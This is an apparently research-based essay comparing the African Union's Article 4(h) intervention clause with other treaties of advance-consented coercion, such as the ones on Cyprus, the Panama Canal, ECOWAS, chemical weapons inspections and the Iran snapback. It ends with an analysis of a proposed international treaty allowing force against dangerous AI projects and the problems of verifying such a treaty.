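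In January 2016, Tanzania, Gambia and Equatorial Guinea objected to the mission on grounds of fact or sovereignty, not Article 53 of the Charter. Resolution 1973 had removed the legal obstacle to intervening in Libya, but the AU still preferred mediation. Legal doubt may have made officials more cautious, but the Assembly has never abandoned an intervention it wanted because the Security Council had not agreed.

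### Who decides that the crimes have occurred

Official findings usually arrive late. Major inquiries into the violence in Darfur, South Sudan, Burundi and Tigray published their conclusions between 22 and 29 months after it began, so leaders who met in the first year could honestly say that nobody had established the facts. The debate over whether Darfur was genocide fits this explanation, as does the demand by Equatorial Guinea's president for clear evidence of genocide or civil war.

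Uncertainty does not seem to be what holds governments back, since clear findings have not changed their behaviour. The UN inquiry on Darfur, the AU's own inquiry on South Sudan and the UN inquiry on Burundi all found at least one of the three crimes, but the PSC did not recommend intervention after any of them. Two of these reports came out after the emergency had partly passed, but that cannot explain inaction in Sudan, where investigators reported on El Fasher within months, while the war continued.

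An independent body with the power to decide whether Article 4(h) applies might still help. Governments can now avoid the question by not raising it, as the AU's leaders did over Burundi. If an independent body made a finding, presidents who did not want to act on it would have to refuse openly, which might embarrass a few of them. The response to existing reports suggests that most would refuse.

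### Troops by invitation

Consensual missions are cheaper and safer than invasions, and they avoid most of the legal argument. If they explain why the AU has never intervened under Article 4(h), we would expect it to send them wherever a host agrees and to consider Article 4(h) where a host refuses. It has generally sent them where hosts agreed. In the Central African Republic, invited troops had served under Central African regional missions since 2002, according to ISS's *PSC Report 182* (2026), and the AU's own mission in 2013 continued the practice.

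The AU did not turn to coercion when governments refused its help, as would be expected if invited missions were the reason it never used Article 4(h). When Burundi refused troops, the AU went back to asking for its consent. When Ethiopia refused mediation in Tigray, the AU took no coercive action. Sudan has had no AU force since the war began in 2023. Invited missions explain why the AU did not need Article 4(h) in some crises, and in Darfur they let the AU appear active while the Sudanese government limited what AU soldiers could do. They do not explain the cases in which the AU had no substitute for intervention.

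Regional blocs are another substitute. Under its principle of subsidiarity, the AU usually gives the nearest bloc first responsibility for a crisis, and it left mediation in Burundi to the East African Community. According to Crisis Group, the AU could not then join the talks without the consent of the region's leaders, even when the talks were making no progress. El Balad reports that Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, the chair of the AU Commission, now wants the AU to formally recognise the blocs' deployments as part of the Standby Force. This would bring the AU's framework closer to what states do, but it might also make it easier to leave a crisis to neighbours who have taken sides.

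Some governments prefer help from outside the continent. ISS's *After a decade of AU reform, collective African security remains elusive* (2026) says that leaders who call for "African solutions" seek external mediators and treat African initiatives as optional. It judges the AU's role in Sudan, Congo, South Sudan, Mozambique and the Sahel to be marginal. If a president can choose between mediators, the AU's disapproval matters less to him.

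### A threat that works without force

A threat can succeed without being carried out, so an unused clause is not necessarily a failure. Burundi is the only case where such an effect might be found. Violence there lulled after the ultimatum, as one would expect if the threat worked, but the lull may have had other causes.

A broader version of the argument is that Article 4(h) deters rulers before any crisis starts. This is almost impossible to test, because a president who decided against a massacre would not announce that the clause had stopped him. The available evidence is against it. Rulers would have had to fear a power they had never seen the AU use. In several of the seven crises, governments committed the crimes and the PSC did not threaten them under Article 4(h). After January 2016, rulers could also see that even an explicit threat might be dropped within weeks.

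### What African citizens prefer

Public opinion in Africa is closer to the presidents' caution than to the wording of Article 4(h). In 2014 and 2015, the African survey network Afrobarometer asked almost 54,000 people in 36 countries to choose between two statements. The first was that governments have a duty to protect free elections and human rights elsewhere in their region, for example through diplomatic pressure, sanctions or armed force. The second was that each country should respect the others' independence and let them decide how to govern themselves.

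Olapade, Selormey and Gninafon (2016), in *Regional integration for Africa*, report that 58 per cent chose independence and 34 per cent the duty to act, while the rest chose neither or did not know. The counts in IHSN's *Afrobarometer Survey 2014-2015, Merged Round 6 Data (36 Countries)* (2021) show that 26 per cent of respondents agreed "very strongly" with independence and 17 per cent with the duty to act. *Public attitudes toward external democracy promotion in Africa* gives average support for the duty as 38 per cent, probably because it leaves out the people who chose neither or did not know, which produces almost exactly that figure.

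| Region or country | Support for a duty to act |
|---|---|
| West Africa | 40% |
| East Africa | 36% |
| Southern Africa | 33% |
| North Africa | 25% |
| Central Africa | 23% |
| Burkina Faso | 66% |
| Burundi | 41% |
| Sudan | 33% |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | 14% |

Burkina Faso was the only country where a majority supported the duty. Olapade and colleagues note that pressure from the AU, ECOWAS, the UN and neighbouring leaders helped to resolve a political crisis there in 2015. Support was highest in Burundi within East Africa and in Sudan within North Africa, but below half in both. Preference for non-interference was stronger among the best educated, at 63 per cent, than among people with no formal schooling, at 51 per cent. Much of that gap arises because more of the less educated respondents said they did not know.

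The question is a poor measure of support for Article 4(h). It combines rigged elections with human rights abuses, and diplomatic pressure with war. It is also about the duty of neighbouring governments, which under Article 4(g) have no right to interfere on their own, and does not mention the AU or mass killing. Someone could reject sanctions over a bad election and still want soldiers sent to stop a genocide. The answers are also more than ten years old. Afrobarometer's *African insights 2026* (2026) has newer results on the AU in general. It found that 55 per cent of people in 38 countries saw the AU's influence on their country as positive and 13 per cent as negative, but this is weak evidence of whether they would want it to send troops.

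The 2014–15 Afrobarometer survey weakens the idea that presidents blocked intervention against the clear wishes of their people. When the PSC threatened to intervene in Burundi, it went further than most respondents across the continent had wanted their governments to go in general. The heads of state then backed down, which brought them in line with the majority view. Their reasons may have had nothing to do with public opinion, since the respondents had no say in the decision and some of the presidents faced no serious elections.

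## Other treaties in which states accepted coercion in advance

The Assembly has never used Article 4(h), but governments have used clauses in other treaties that permit coercion against a state that consented in advance. Three of the best known allow force, at least according to those who have used them: a 1960 treaty on Cyprus, a 1977 treaty on the Panama Canal and a 1999 security protocol in West Africa. Two others, on chemical weapons and on Iran's nuclear programme, allow only inspections and sanctions.

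### Cyprus

When Cyprus became independent from Britain in August 1960, many in its Greek Cypriot majority wanted to join Greece, and about a fifth of the population was Turkish Cypriot. Under the Treaty of Guarantee, Cyprus promised to uphold a constitution that divided power between the two communities and not to unite with another state. Greece, Turkey and Britain guaranteed the arrangement.

Article IV, as it appears in the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Treaty Concerning The Establishment of The Republic of Cyprus*, requires the three guarantors to consult each other if someone breaches the treaty. If they cannot act together, each "reserves the right to take action" with the sole aim of restoring the state of affairs the treaty created. Cyprus has no vote on whether a breach has occurred or on what to do about it. The Greek Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Treaty of Guarantee* (2024)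 has almost identical wording, so the long dispute over Article IV is about its meaning. The Cyprus Mail opinion article *How Cyprus paid the price of vague wording* complains that the text does not specify whether "action" includes force.

On 15 July 1974 the military government in Athens backed a coup against the president of Cyprus, Archbishop Makarios, and the plotters replaced him with a supporter of union with Greece. Turkey's prime minister flew to London and asked Britain to act jointly with Turkey, but Britain declined. On 19 July Makarios appealed to the Security Council to restore constitutional order, but he did not ask Turkey to invade. Turkish troops landed on 20 July.

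The coup leader resigned on 23 July, and the president of the Cypriot parliament took over, as the constitution provided. If Turkey had stopped there, it could have argued that it had done what Article IV allowed. But it attacked again on 14 August, after peace talks failed, and occupied more than a third of the island. Turkey's defenders say that power-sharing had already collapsed in 1963, so there was no working constitution to restore, but dividing the island did not restore it either. The Security Council formally disapproved of the unilateral military action, but Turkish troops are still on the island.

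### The Panama Canal

The United States built the Panama Canal and governed the land on both sides of it. In two treaties signed in September 1977, it agreed to hand over the canal by the end of 1999 and, together with Panama, to keep it neutral and open to all ships. The US Senate would not approve the neutrality treaty without changes. The text published in the United Nations Treaty Series, *Treaty concerning the permanent neutrality and operation of the Panama Canal* (1980), includes the Senate's conditions.

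Under the 1977 treaty on the Panama Canal's neutrality, if the canal closes or someone interferes with its operation, the United States and Panama may each independently take the steps they think necessary, "including the use of military force in the Republic of Panama". Under an American understanding, the country taking action decides for itself whether there is a threat to the canal. However, an amendment to the same treaty states that the United States has no right to intervene in Panama's internal affairs.

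Panama accepted the American conditions when it ratified the treaty, but it added a declaration that cited Article 2(4) of the UN Charter and promised to reject any attempt to intervene in its affairs. Each government could therefore present its preferred interpretation of the treaty to its public.

In December 1989 American troops invaded Panama and overthrew its ruler, Manuel Noriega. President George H. W. Bush listed protection of the canal treaties among his reasons, but at the United Nations his government justified the invasion mainly as self-defence. The condition on reopening the canal did not fit the situation well, because ships were using the canal until the invasion closed it for about a day. Guillermo Endara, who had won an election that Noriega annulled, also approved the invasion and was sworn in as president on an American base as it began. The UN General Assembly deplored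 the invasion by 75 votes to 20.

The American reading of the neutrality treaty still matters. In February 2025 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, told Panama that Chinese influence over the canal area violated the treaty, and that without immediate changes the United States would take the measures necessary to protect its rights. Panama's president, José Raúl Mulino, denied any violation. That April he agreed to let American troops train at Panamanian sites, which gave the United States a military presence by ad hoc consent.

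### The West African protocol

ECOWAS sent troops into Liberia and Sierra Leone in the 1990s without clear rules for doing so. In December 1999 its leaders signed a protocol to provide such rules. According to *Writing the Script* (Hartmann and Striebinger 2015), the protocol allows a majority to decide on military intervention against the will of the target country.

ECOWAS's *Protocol Relating to the Mechanism for Conflict Prevention, Management, Resolution, Peace-Keeping* differs from Article 4(h) in several ways that make intervention easier:

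- **Grounds:** it covers massive human rights violations, internal conflicts that threaten a humanitarian disaster, and the overthrow of an elected government. The council that decides can also add "any other situation".
- **Votes:** the decision belongs to a Mediation and Security Council of nine states. Six are a quorum, and two-thirds of those present can authorise "all forms of intervention", so four governments may be enough.
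- **The target:** it has no veto. If it happens to sit on the council it can vote, since no rule requires it to withdraw.
- **The United Nations:** ECOWAS must inform it of a military intervention, but the protocol does not require its permission.

The protocol also applied provisionally from the day the presidents signed it, before any parliament had ratified it. A member that wants to leave must give a year's notice, as under the Constitutive Act.

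ECOWAS used force successfully in The Gambia, a country of about two million people that Senegal surrounds except on the coast. President Yahya Jammeh lost the election of December 2016, conceded, then changed his mind. ECOWAS leaders resolved to take all necessary measures to enforce the result. The PSC announced that it would stop recognising Jammeh as president when his term ended on 19 January 2017.

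On that day the winner, Adama Barrow, took the oath at the Gambian embassy in Senegal and asked for help. The UN Security Council backed ECOWAS in a resolution that called for political means first and did not authorise force. Senegalese troops crossed the border within hours, then paused while West African leaders talked to Jammeh. The head of the Gambian army had said his men would not fight. Jammeh left the country two days later.

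Because Barrow had invited the troops, the intervention in The Gambia does not clearly show whether the 1999 protocol is enough without an invitation. It resembles the 1998 intervention in Sierra Leone, where the elected president had also asked for help from abroad. But the ECOWAS leaders had threatened force in December, before anyone with a claim to the presidency could invite them, and the threat was credible because Senegal and Nigeria were ready to carry it out.

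In July 2023 soldiers in Niger detained the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. ECOWAS imposed severe sanctions and gave the soldiers a week to reinstate him, threatening force if they refused. After the deadline passed, ECOWAS activated its standby force on 10 August. Its defence chiefs later announced that they had agreed on a date for the intervention, but they never gave the order.

Niger was a much harder target than The Gambia. It is more than twice the size of France, and its army supported the coup. The military governments of Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an attack on Niger as an attack on themselves. Nigeria, which would have supplied many of the troops, was divided, and its Senate urged the president to look for other options.

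The AU did not back ECOWAS's plan to deploy troops in Niger. The PSC met on 14 August and took eight days to publish its decision. It suspended Niger, only "took note" of the ECOWAS plan, and asked the AU Commission to assess the security and economic effects of a deployment. Under the PSC Protocol the AU has primary responsibility for peace in Africa, so ECOWAS could reasonably have wanted more support. The PSC was no more willing to support force against a junta than it had been against Burundi's government, although the AU's rules on coups are among its firmest.

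Partly because of this threat, Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso announced in January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS, and they left a year later. The bloc could then no longer claim the advance consent they had given by accepting the protocol. ECOWAS is still willing to use force. When soldiers tried to seize power in Benin in December 2025, Nigerian aircraft attacked them and ECOWAS ordered troops to the country, but in this case the government had asked for help.

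### Chemical weapons inspections on demand

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and has 193 parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects sites that members declare. For sites that a government might be hiding, *CWC Treaty Article 09* lets any party request a challenge inspection at any location in any other party's territory, to be "conducted anywhere without delay".

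A state suspected of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot refuse a challenge inspection. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters (31) of the 41 members of the OPCW's Executive Council decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. The inspected state can still negotiate what the inspectors see and cover sensitive equipment. By contrast, an intervention under Article 4(h) goes ahead only if 37 governments agree. Some proposed AI treaties have since included clauses similar to the Convention's.

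No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nor has any state invoked the Convention's separate procedure for investigating alleged use. Governments have instead requested ad hoc missions, for example to Syria, Iraq, Ukraine and Britain. The director-general of the OPCW (2025) told members in October that the secretariat cannot initiate an investigation itself.

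States have had obvious occasions to request a challenge inspection. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syria after a chemical attack in the town of Douma. The law article *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. In November 2026 Britain responded to chemical weapons allegations against Sudan by again urging the country to finish its own investigation (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*), although any party to the convention could demand an inspection there.

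A shortage of inspectors does not explain this. The OPCW trains for challenge inspections every year, much as the AU kept preparing its Standby Force. However, by May 2025, 51 parties had not named the airports or other entry points that inspectors would use. The organisation was also missing a quarter of its budget in late 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). Even in the better-funded years, no state had requested a challenge inspection.

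The more likely explanation is that a request exposes a government to risks that a quiet diplomatic inquiry does not. The government may have to reveal what its spies know, and the accused may move the evidence before the inspectors arrive. If they find nothing, the accused can claim to be innocent. The accuser can also expect a demand to inspect its own sites in return.

### The Iran snapback

In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231 and ended its earlier sanctions. Western governments wanted a way to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, and expected Russia or China to veto any new sanctions resolution.

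The negotiators solved this by having the Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, not on whether to restore them. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If no member proposed one, the Council's president had to, according to the draft reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library (2025). If the resolution failed, the old sanctions came back automatically. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Amvane's and Tladi's proposals for African interventions would reverse the veto in a similar way.

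Iran accepted this as part of the bargain, though the Security Council does not need a state's consent to impose sanctions on it. Russia and China made the more unusual concession by agreeing in advance to give up their vetoes on one subject.

The United States tried to use the mechanism in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Most Council members said the United States was no longer a participant, and the attempt failed. On 28 August 2025 France, Germany and Britain triggered the mechanism, citing Iran's "clear and deliberate" violations, according to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*. Their right to do so would have expired that October.

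On 19 September, the draft resolution to continue sanctions relief for Iran received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). Iran addressed the meeting but had no vote. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received only four votes in favour (Massoud, 2025, *UN Security Council blocks bid to delay Iran 'snapback' sanctions*). The sanctions returned that weekend.

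The reversal decided the outcome. Nine members had voted against relief, the number needed to pass a resolution, but Russia and China could have vetoed new sanctions proposed in the usual way.

Russia argued that the three Europeans had skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes and had broken its terms themselves. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification by one participant. The resolution's text favours Britain on that point, since the test is what the notifying state "believes". But Russia and China still do not accept that the sanctions are in force, and no voting rule can make them enforce the sanctions. Iran responded to the sanctions' return by saying it would suspend a new agreement with the UN's nuclear inspectors, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

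### When states use such clauses

| Clause | Who can start it | Who decides | Target's vote | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus, 1960 | Any of three guarantors | The same guarantor, after consulting | None | Turkey invaded in 1974 and stayed |
| Panama Canal, 1977 | The United States (or Panama) | The same state | None | Never clearly; a minor argument for the 1989 invasion |
| ECOWAS, 1999 | The bloc's leaders, council or secretariat, a member, the AU or the UN | Two-thirds of those present on a nine-state council | Only if it sits on the council | The Gambia, 2017; threat dropped over Niger, 2023 |
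| Chemical weapons inspections, 1997 | Any party | Automatic unless three-quarters of the Executive Council object | None | Never |
| Iran snapback, 2015 | Any state in the deal | Automatic unless the Security Council votes for relief | None | Sanctions restored, 2025 |
| Article 4(h), 2001 | In practice, the PSC | Two-thirds of all AU members | Yes, unless suspended | Never; threat dropped over Burundi, 2016 |

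Letting one government trigger a clause alone seems to matter only when some government badly wants the result. Turkey acted in Cyprus because it wanted to stop the island from joining Greece, and the three European governments wanted to act on Iran before their right to do so expired. A single state can also trigger a challenge inspection, but none has. Article 4(h), which needs the most votes, has never led to an intervention.

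The cases give little evidence that states use milder measures more readily. A visit by inspectors, the mildest measure in the table, has never happened, while Turkey carried out the most severe, an invasion. The decision seems to depend on how much the acting government stands to lose, which can be a lot even for an inspection.

A target's weakness matters most when the measure is force. Cyprus was small and close to Turkey, and the Gambian army would not fight. ECOWAS backed down over Niger, which had allies. Iran was much stronger than any of them, but the Security Council could restore sanctions without sending anyone into the country. On this evidence, even a much lower voting threshold in the Assembly would not have led to intervention in Sudan or Ethiopia, though it might have made intervention more likely in a smaller state.

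Clauses that one government can trigger are also easier to abuse. Turkey judged for itself when Article IV applied and how long its troops should stay. If Article 4(h) had let any neighbouring state decide to intervene, one would probably have done so by now. Sudan's neighbours would be entitled to intervene there, even though several of them have taken sides in its war.

Six clauses are too few to prove any of this, and they are hand-picked, because each is well known partly for having led to intervention or for conspicuously not having done so. Including older treaties would change the count. A 1903 treaty let the United States intervene in Cuba, and American troops occupied the island from 1906 to 1909. A 1921 treaty let Soviet troops enter Persia in some circumstances, and the Soviet Union cited it when it invaded in 1941. Both fit the pattern of a powerful state acting against a weaker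 neighbour, but they predate the UN Charter, and the law on force was much more permissive then.

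## Would states consent in advance to intervention against their own AI programmes?

Some researchers want governments to sign a treaty that would permit force against dangerous AI projects, including those in the countries that sign it. They fear artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking. They argue that nobody yet knows how to control such a system and that it could kill everyone, so a company building it in one country would endanger people in all the others. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. Experts disagree widely about the risk, and a government that thought it small would have no reason to consider such a treaty.

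The UN Security Council could in principle order a state to stop, but the United States and China, which lead in AI, can each veto its resolutions. The Council might also be too slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to train a model of the size that their draft treaty prohibits. If training speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, 1,000 of them would need about 12 days and 10,000 little more than one day. Six weeks passed between the AU's ultimatum to Burundi and the summit that dropped it.

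No published work seems to have connected Article 4(h) with treaties on AI. Lawyers who study advance consent still write about cases such as the ECOWAS threat against Niger, the subject of *Anticipatory consent to military intervention* (2023). Scher and colleagues cite treaties on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and warships as precedents, but not the Constitutive Act. Neither they nor the lawyers have had a chance to criticise the comparison that follows.

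### The November 2025 draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. They published their draft in November 2025 as an example of what governments could sign, and concede that the political will for it does not exist.

The draft would limit the size of training runs, which are the computations that create or modify AI models. Engineers measure a run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Parties would also have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in declared, monitored facilities, and stop research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.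 An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would run the system and decide by consensus.

Article XII covers enforcement by force. If there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is working towards ASI in breach of the rules, or is about to, any single party may take Protective Actions. These include hacking a project to sabotage it, seizing chips, and military strikes on computing hardware. The target may be a party or an outsider. The acting state does not need the approval of the Executive Council or the Security Council. The article does set limits:

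- Force is a last resort. Except in emergencies, sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council should come first.
- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the acting state must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical".
- The acting state may not use the action to take territory, change a government or seize resources.
- It must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop.
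- It must stop once the danger has ended.

Article 4(h) has no comparable limits on the purpose, size or length of an operation. The 1960 treaty on Cyprus limited the guarantors' aim but did not explicitly ban permanent occupation. Such a ban might at least have made Turkey's position harder to defend.

The acting state first judges for itself whether it has kept to these limits. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards, and if it finds that the force was unnecessary or badly targeted, it can demand extra monitoring or call for sanctions. But the Executive Council decides by consensus, and the draft does not require a member to step aside when its own conduct is under review. The United States or China could therefore presumably block a finding against itself. The PSC has a better rule, since a state must withdraw while the others discuss its case.

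In their notes on Article XII, Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty could leave all this unstated, as similar agreements often do. They spell it out because they think deterrence works better when every government knows what will happen, and because an explicit clause can include rules against misuse. They want narrowly targeted airstrikes to be available even against a government that sincerely believes its superintelligence will be good for the world. They also hope short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling before using force. A government accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. But they concede no agreement can stop a state from acting when it believes its security is at stake.

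### Self-defence and the promise not to retaliate

Article XII relies on self-defence. It cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and asserts that self-defence may require pre-emptive action because of the scale and speed of the threat. On this reasoning, a state would not need anyone's consent to bomb a data centre.

In a later paragraph, the parties consent in advance by agreeing not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocations, aggression or a justification for force, and not to answer them with reprisals or sanctions. A government that ratified the agreement would be promising not to retaliate if another party lawfully bombed its data centres under Article XII.

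One could argue that this promise amounts to consent, because the state has agreed beforehand that the attack does not wrong it. That would raise the same disputes as Article 4(h). The ban on aggression is a peremptory norm, so two states cannot agree to exempt themselves from it. The promise would work only if it made the strike consensual, and a government might withdraw its consent while the aircraft were on their way.

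The promise also has a weakness that Article 4(h) lacks. It covers only actions that meet Article XII's conditions, and a government under attack will almost certainly claim that the attack does not meet them. It will argue that the evidence was wrong, or that the attacker should have tried sanctions first. The Assembly would have settled such questions, at least formally, before an intervention under Article 4(h), whereas the ruling under Article XII comes after the strike, when the target has already had to decide whether to retaliate.

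A treaty cannot bind states without their consent, so strikes on states outside the agreement would depend entirely on the claim of self-defence. The attacker could not rely on Kevin Jon Heller's argument that force under Article 4(h) is consensual.

A party also could not escape intervention by leaving. Article XV requires 12 months' notice, about as long as the Constitutive Act requires, but the departing state must also give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other states may still take Protective Actions against it after it has left, whereas the AU's right to intervene ends when a state's membership ends.

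Smaller parties would be consenting to future rule changes as well as the current text. Under Article XIV, amendments take effect as soon as the Executive Council agrees, so the United States and China could change the rules for everybody. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could also change the training limits immediately, for up to thirty days. African governments kept far more control over amendments. Their 2003 amendment to Article 4(h) is still not in force because too few of them have ratified it.

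### Article 4(h) and Article XII side by side

| | Article 4(h) | Article XII of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | War crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity | "Credible evidence" of work towards ASI in breach of the agreement, or of imminent plans for it |
| Who decides | The Assembly, by consensus or two-thirds of all members | Any one party |
| Timing | Decision before the intervention | Action first, review afterwards |
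| Target's vote | One of 55, unless suspended | None on the action; the United States and China could block the review |
| Means | Not defined; usually read as military intervention | Sabotage, seizure of chips, strikes on hardware |
| Possible targets | Member states | Parties, outsiders and states that have left |
| Legal basis | Advance consent, according to its supporters | Self-defence, with a promise not to retaliate |

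The draft avoids the problem of proving intent, which arises with genocide under Article 4(h). Under Article II of the draft, anyone who develops AI without authorisation and above the training limits "shall be assumed" to be aiming at superintelligence. This presumption makes the rule easier to apply, but a state could suffer a strike over a model that a company was training for ordinary commercial reasons. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the proposed limit.

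The draft also omits a condition in Perez-Leon-Acevedo's test for Article 4(h), that the target state is unwilling or unable to stop the crime itself. Article XII lets a party act against a "State or other actor", which includes a private company. If the government was already closing the company's project down, the requirement that force be necessary would usually protect it. It would be safer to state the condition explicitly, since a hasty attacker might not check whether the government was acting.

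### Other drafts

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a shorter treaty built around a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train a model. It called for emergency plans and for negotiations on an agency to enforce the cap. It left the hardest question, what the agency could do to a state that did not comply, to those negotiations. This made the treaty easier to sign, but signatories would know less about what they were accepting.

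A second version of the MIRI draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for a halt. Its drafters admit that they are "not well-versed in international law". Its Article XII is almost the same, but its institutions are closer to the United Nations'. The Executive Council has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the Security Council, and it approves surprise inspections by majority vote. No member has a veto. After reviewing a Protective Action, the council must also report to a conference of all the parties.

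*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the technical measures in eight proposals published between 2024 and 2025, including the November 2025 draft. Seven include inspectors on site, and six include challenge inspections like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Four include kill switches, which would let someone outside the data centre turn off its chips, and three include licences that a chip needs to keep running. Six include at least one of these ways to stop chips remotely. The comparison covers only technical measures, so it does not show how many of the proposals would also allow military strikes.

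### Legal objections to striking AI facilities

Self-defence under Article 51 requires an armed attack, and training an AI model is not one. Some governments accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but a training run that might one day lead to a dangerous system is much further from an attack than an army massing at the border. Christian Wyse's attempt to justify Article 4(h) as collective self-defence must meet the same requirement.

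The closest precedent is Israel's 1981 bombing of a nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Israel argued that it was preventing Iraq from building a weapon that would threaten Israel's existence, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

Supporters of Article XII can reply that the Charter's drafters did not foresee a danger that gives no second chance. If superintelligence would kill everyone, waiting for an armed attack would be absurd. This is a serious argument for changing the law, but it is less convincing as an account of existing law. A rule that allowed force before an armed attack would also be hard to confine to AI, since a government could use the same reasoning to justify bombing a neighbour's biology laboratory.

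Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They also cite the Stuxnet computer virus, which the United States and Israel reportedly built and which destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010. None of the targeted states had agreed to the attack in advance, so the cases show only that strong states sometimes destroy the weapons programmes of weaker ones.

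Civilians would also be at risk. The law of armed conflict allows attacks only on military objectives, and training a banned model in a commercial data centre does not obviously make it one. The same building may hold hospital records or process bank payments. Scher and colleagues think states could probably shut data centres down without much collateral damage, although many are near cities. They mention that another agreement might treat AI data centres as military facilities, which would weaken this objection but would also make every such building a target in wartime.

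### Reasons a state might sign

All 55 African states accepted Article 4(h), which shows that governments will sometimes ratify a clause that permits force on their own territory. The clause came with membership of an organisation they wanted to join, and using it required many votes. Under the MIRI draft, only parties could own large groups of AI chips, and parties would normally refuse to sell such chips to anyone else. A country that imports its chips would have to sign or go without. This is stronger pressure than the AU ever applied, and most of these countries have no AI project that others would want to attack.

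The shared danger could also make states more willing to consent. African presidents were deciding whether to protect people in other countries, usually at no risk to themselves. A government that believed superintelligence was dangerous would be protecting its own population, so it would care much more about having a right to act. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares this with nuclear weapons. He argues that states accepted international inspections they might otherwise have found costly and intrusive because they were convinced that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk.

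Finally, the measures are narrower than an invasion. A cyberattack can ruin a training run without killing anyone, and the draft forbids regime change. Many of the leaders who worried about Article 4(h) feared for their own hold on power, which Article XII threatens less directly.

These arguments are strongest for countries that are not building the most advanced AI. Their signatures would still help by making it harder to move a banned project abroad, but a treaty that only these countries obeyed would not stop the projects its supporters fear most.

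### The likely targets have nuclear weapons

The AU never seriously considered invading Ethiopia, and the main targets of an AI clause, the United States and China, are far stronger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that each could strike the other's data centres, and notes that both have nuclear weapons. It warns that leaders are more likely to miscalculate when a crisis forces them to decide quickly.

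Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival states would attack each other's AI projects even without a treaty. They expect states to begin with spying and covert sabotage and to escalate if those fail, and they describe this as the default. If they are right, Article XII would only add rules to something governments would do anyway, and an attack under agreed rules is less likely to start a war than one without them.

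But Hendrycks and his co-authors also observe that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. The attacker's fear of retaliation is the main protection for such a building, and Article XII asks each party to give up that protection. Washington would have to believe that Beijing would keep a treaty promise not to retaliate even after losing its best data centres, and Beijing would have to believe the same of Washington. It is hard to imagine either country's general staff planning on that basis. The promise might hold, and so be useful, after a small act of sabotage if the victim wanted an excuse not to escalate.

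### The evidence would be technical and disputed

A banned training run would be harder to detect than a massacre, which leaves bodies and witnesses, because from outside the data centre looks like any other large building that uses a lot of electricity. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. They report that the research group Epoch AI, using public sources, had located facilities holding only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch had traced about 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch was looking only for large sites, and intelligence agencies would do better, but many chips could still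 be at undeclared sites.

The problem would get worse with time. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability to about a third each year. To stay equally safe, the parties would have to keep lowering their limits on computation and look for ever smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips would be the first part of any such agreement to become impossible. Governments would then be acting on weaker evidence against more suspects.

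Breaches of the research ban can also trigger Protective Actions, and would be even harder to prove. A few people with ordinary computers might be able to develop a new method. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 kinds of mechanism that governments could use to check for banned research. The MIRI draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and records of where researchers work. Such information can justify further questions, but it is a poor basis for an air strike.

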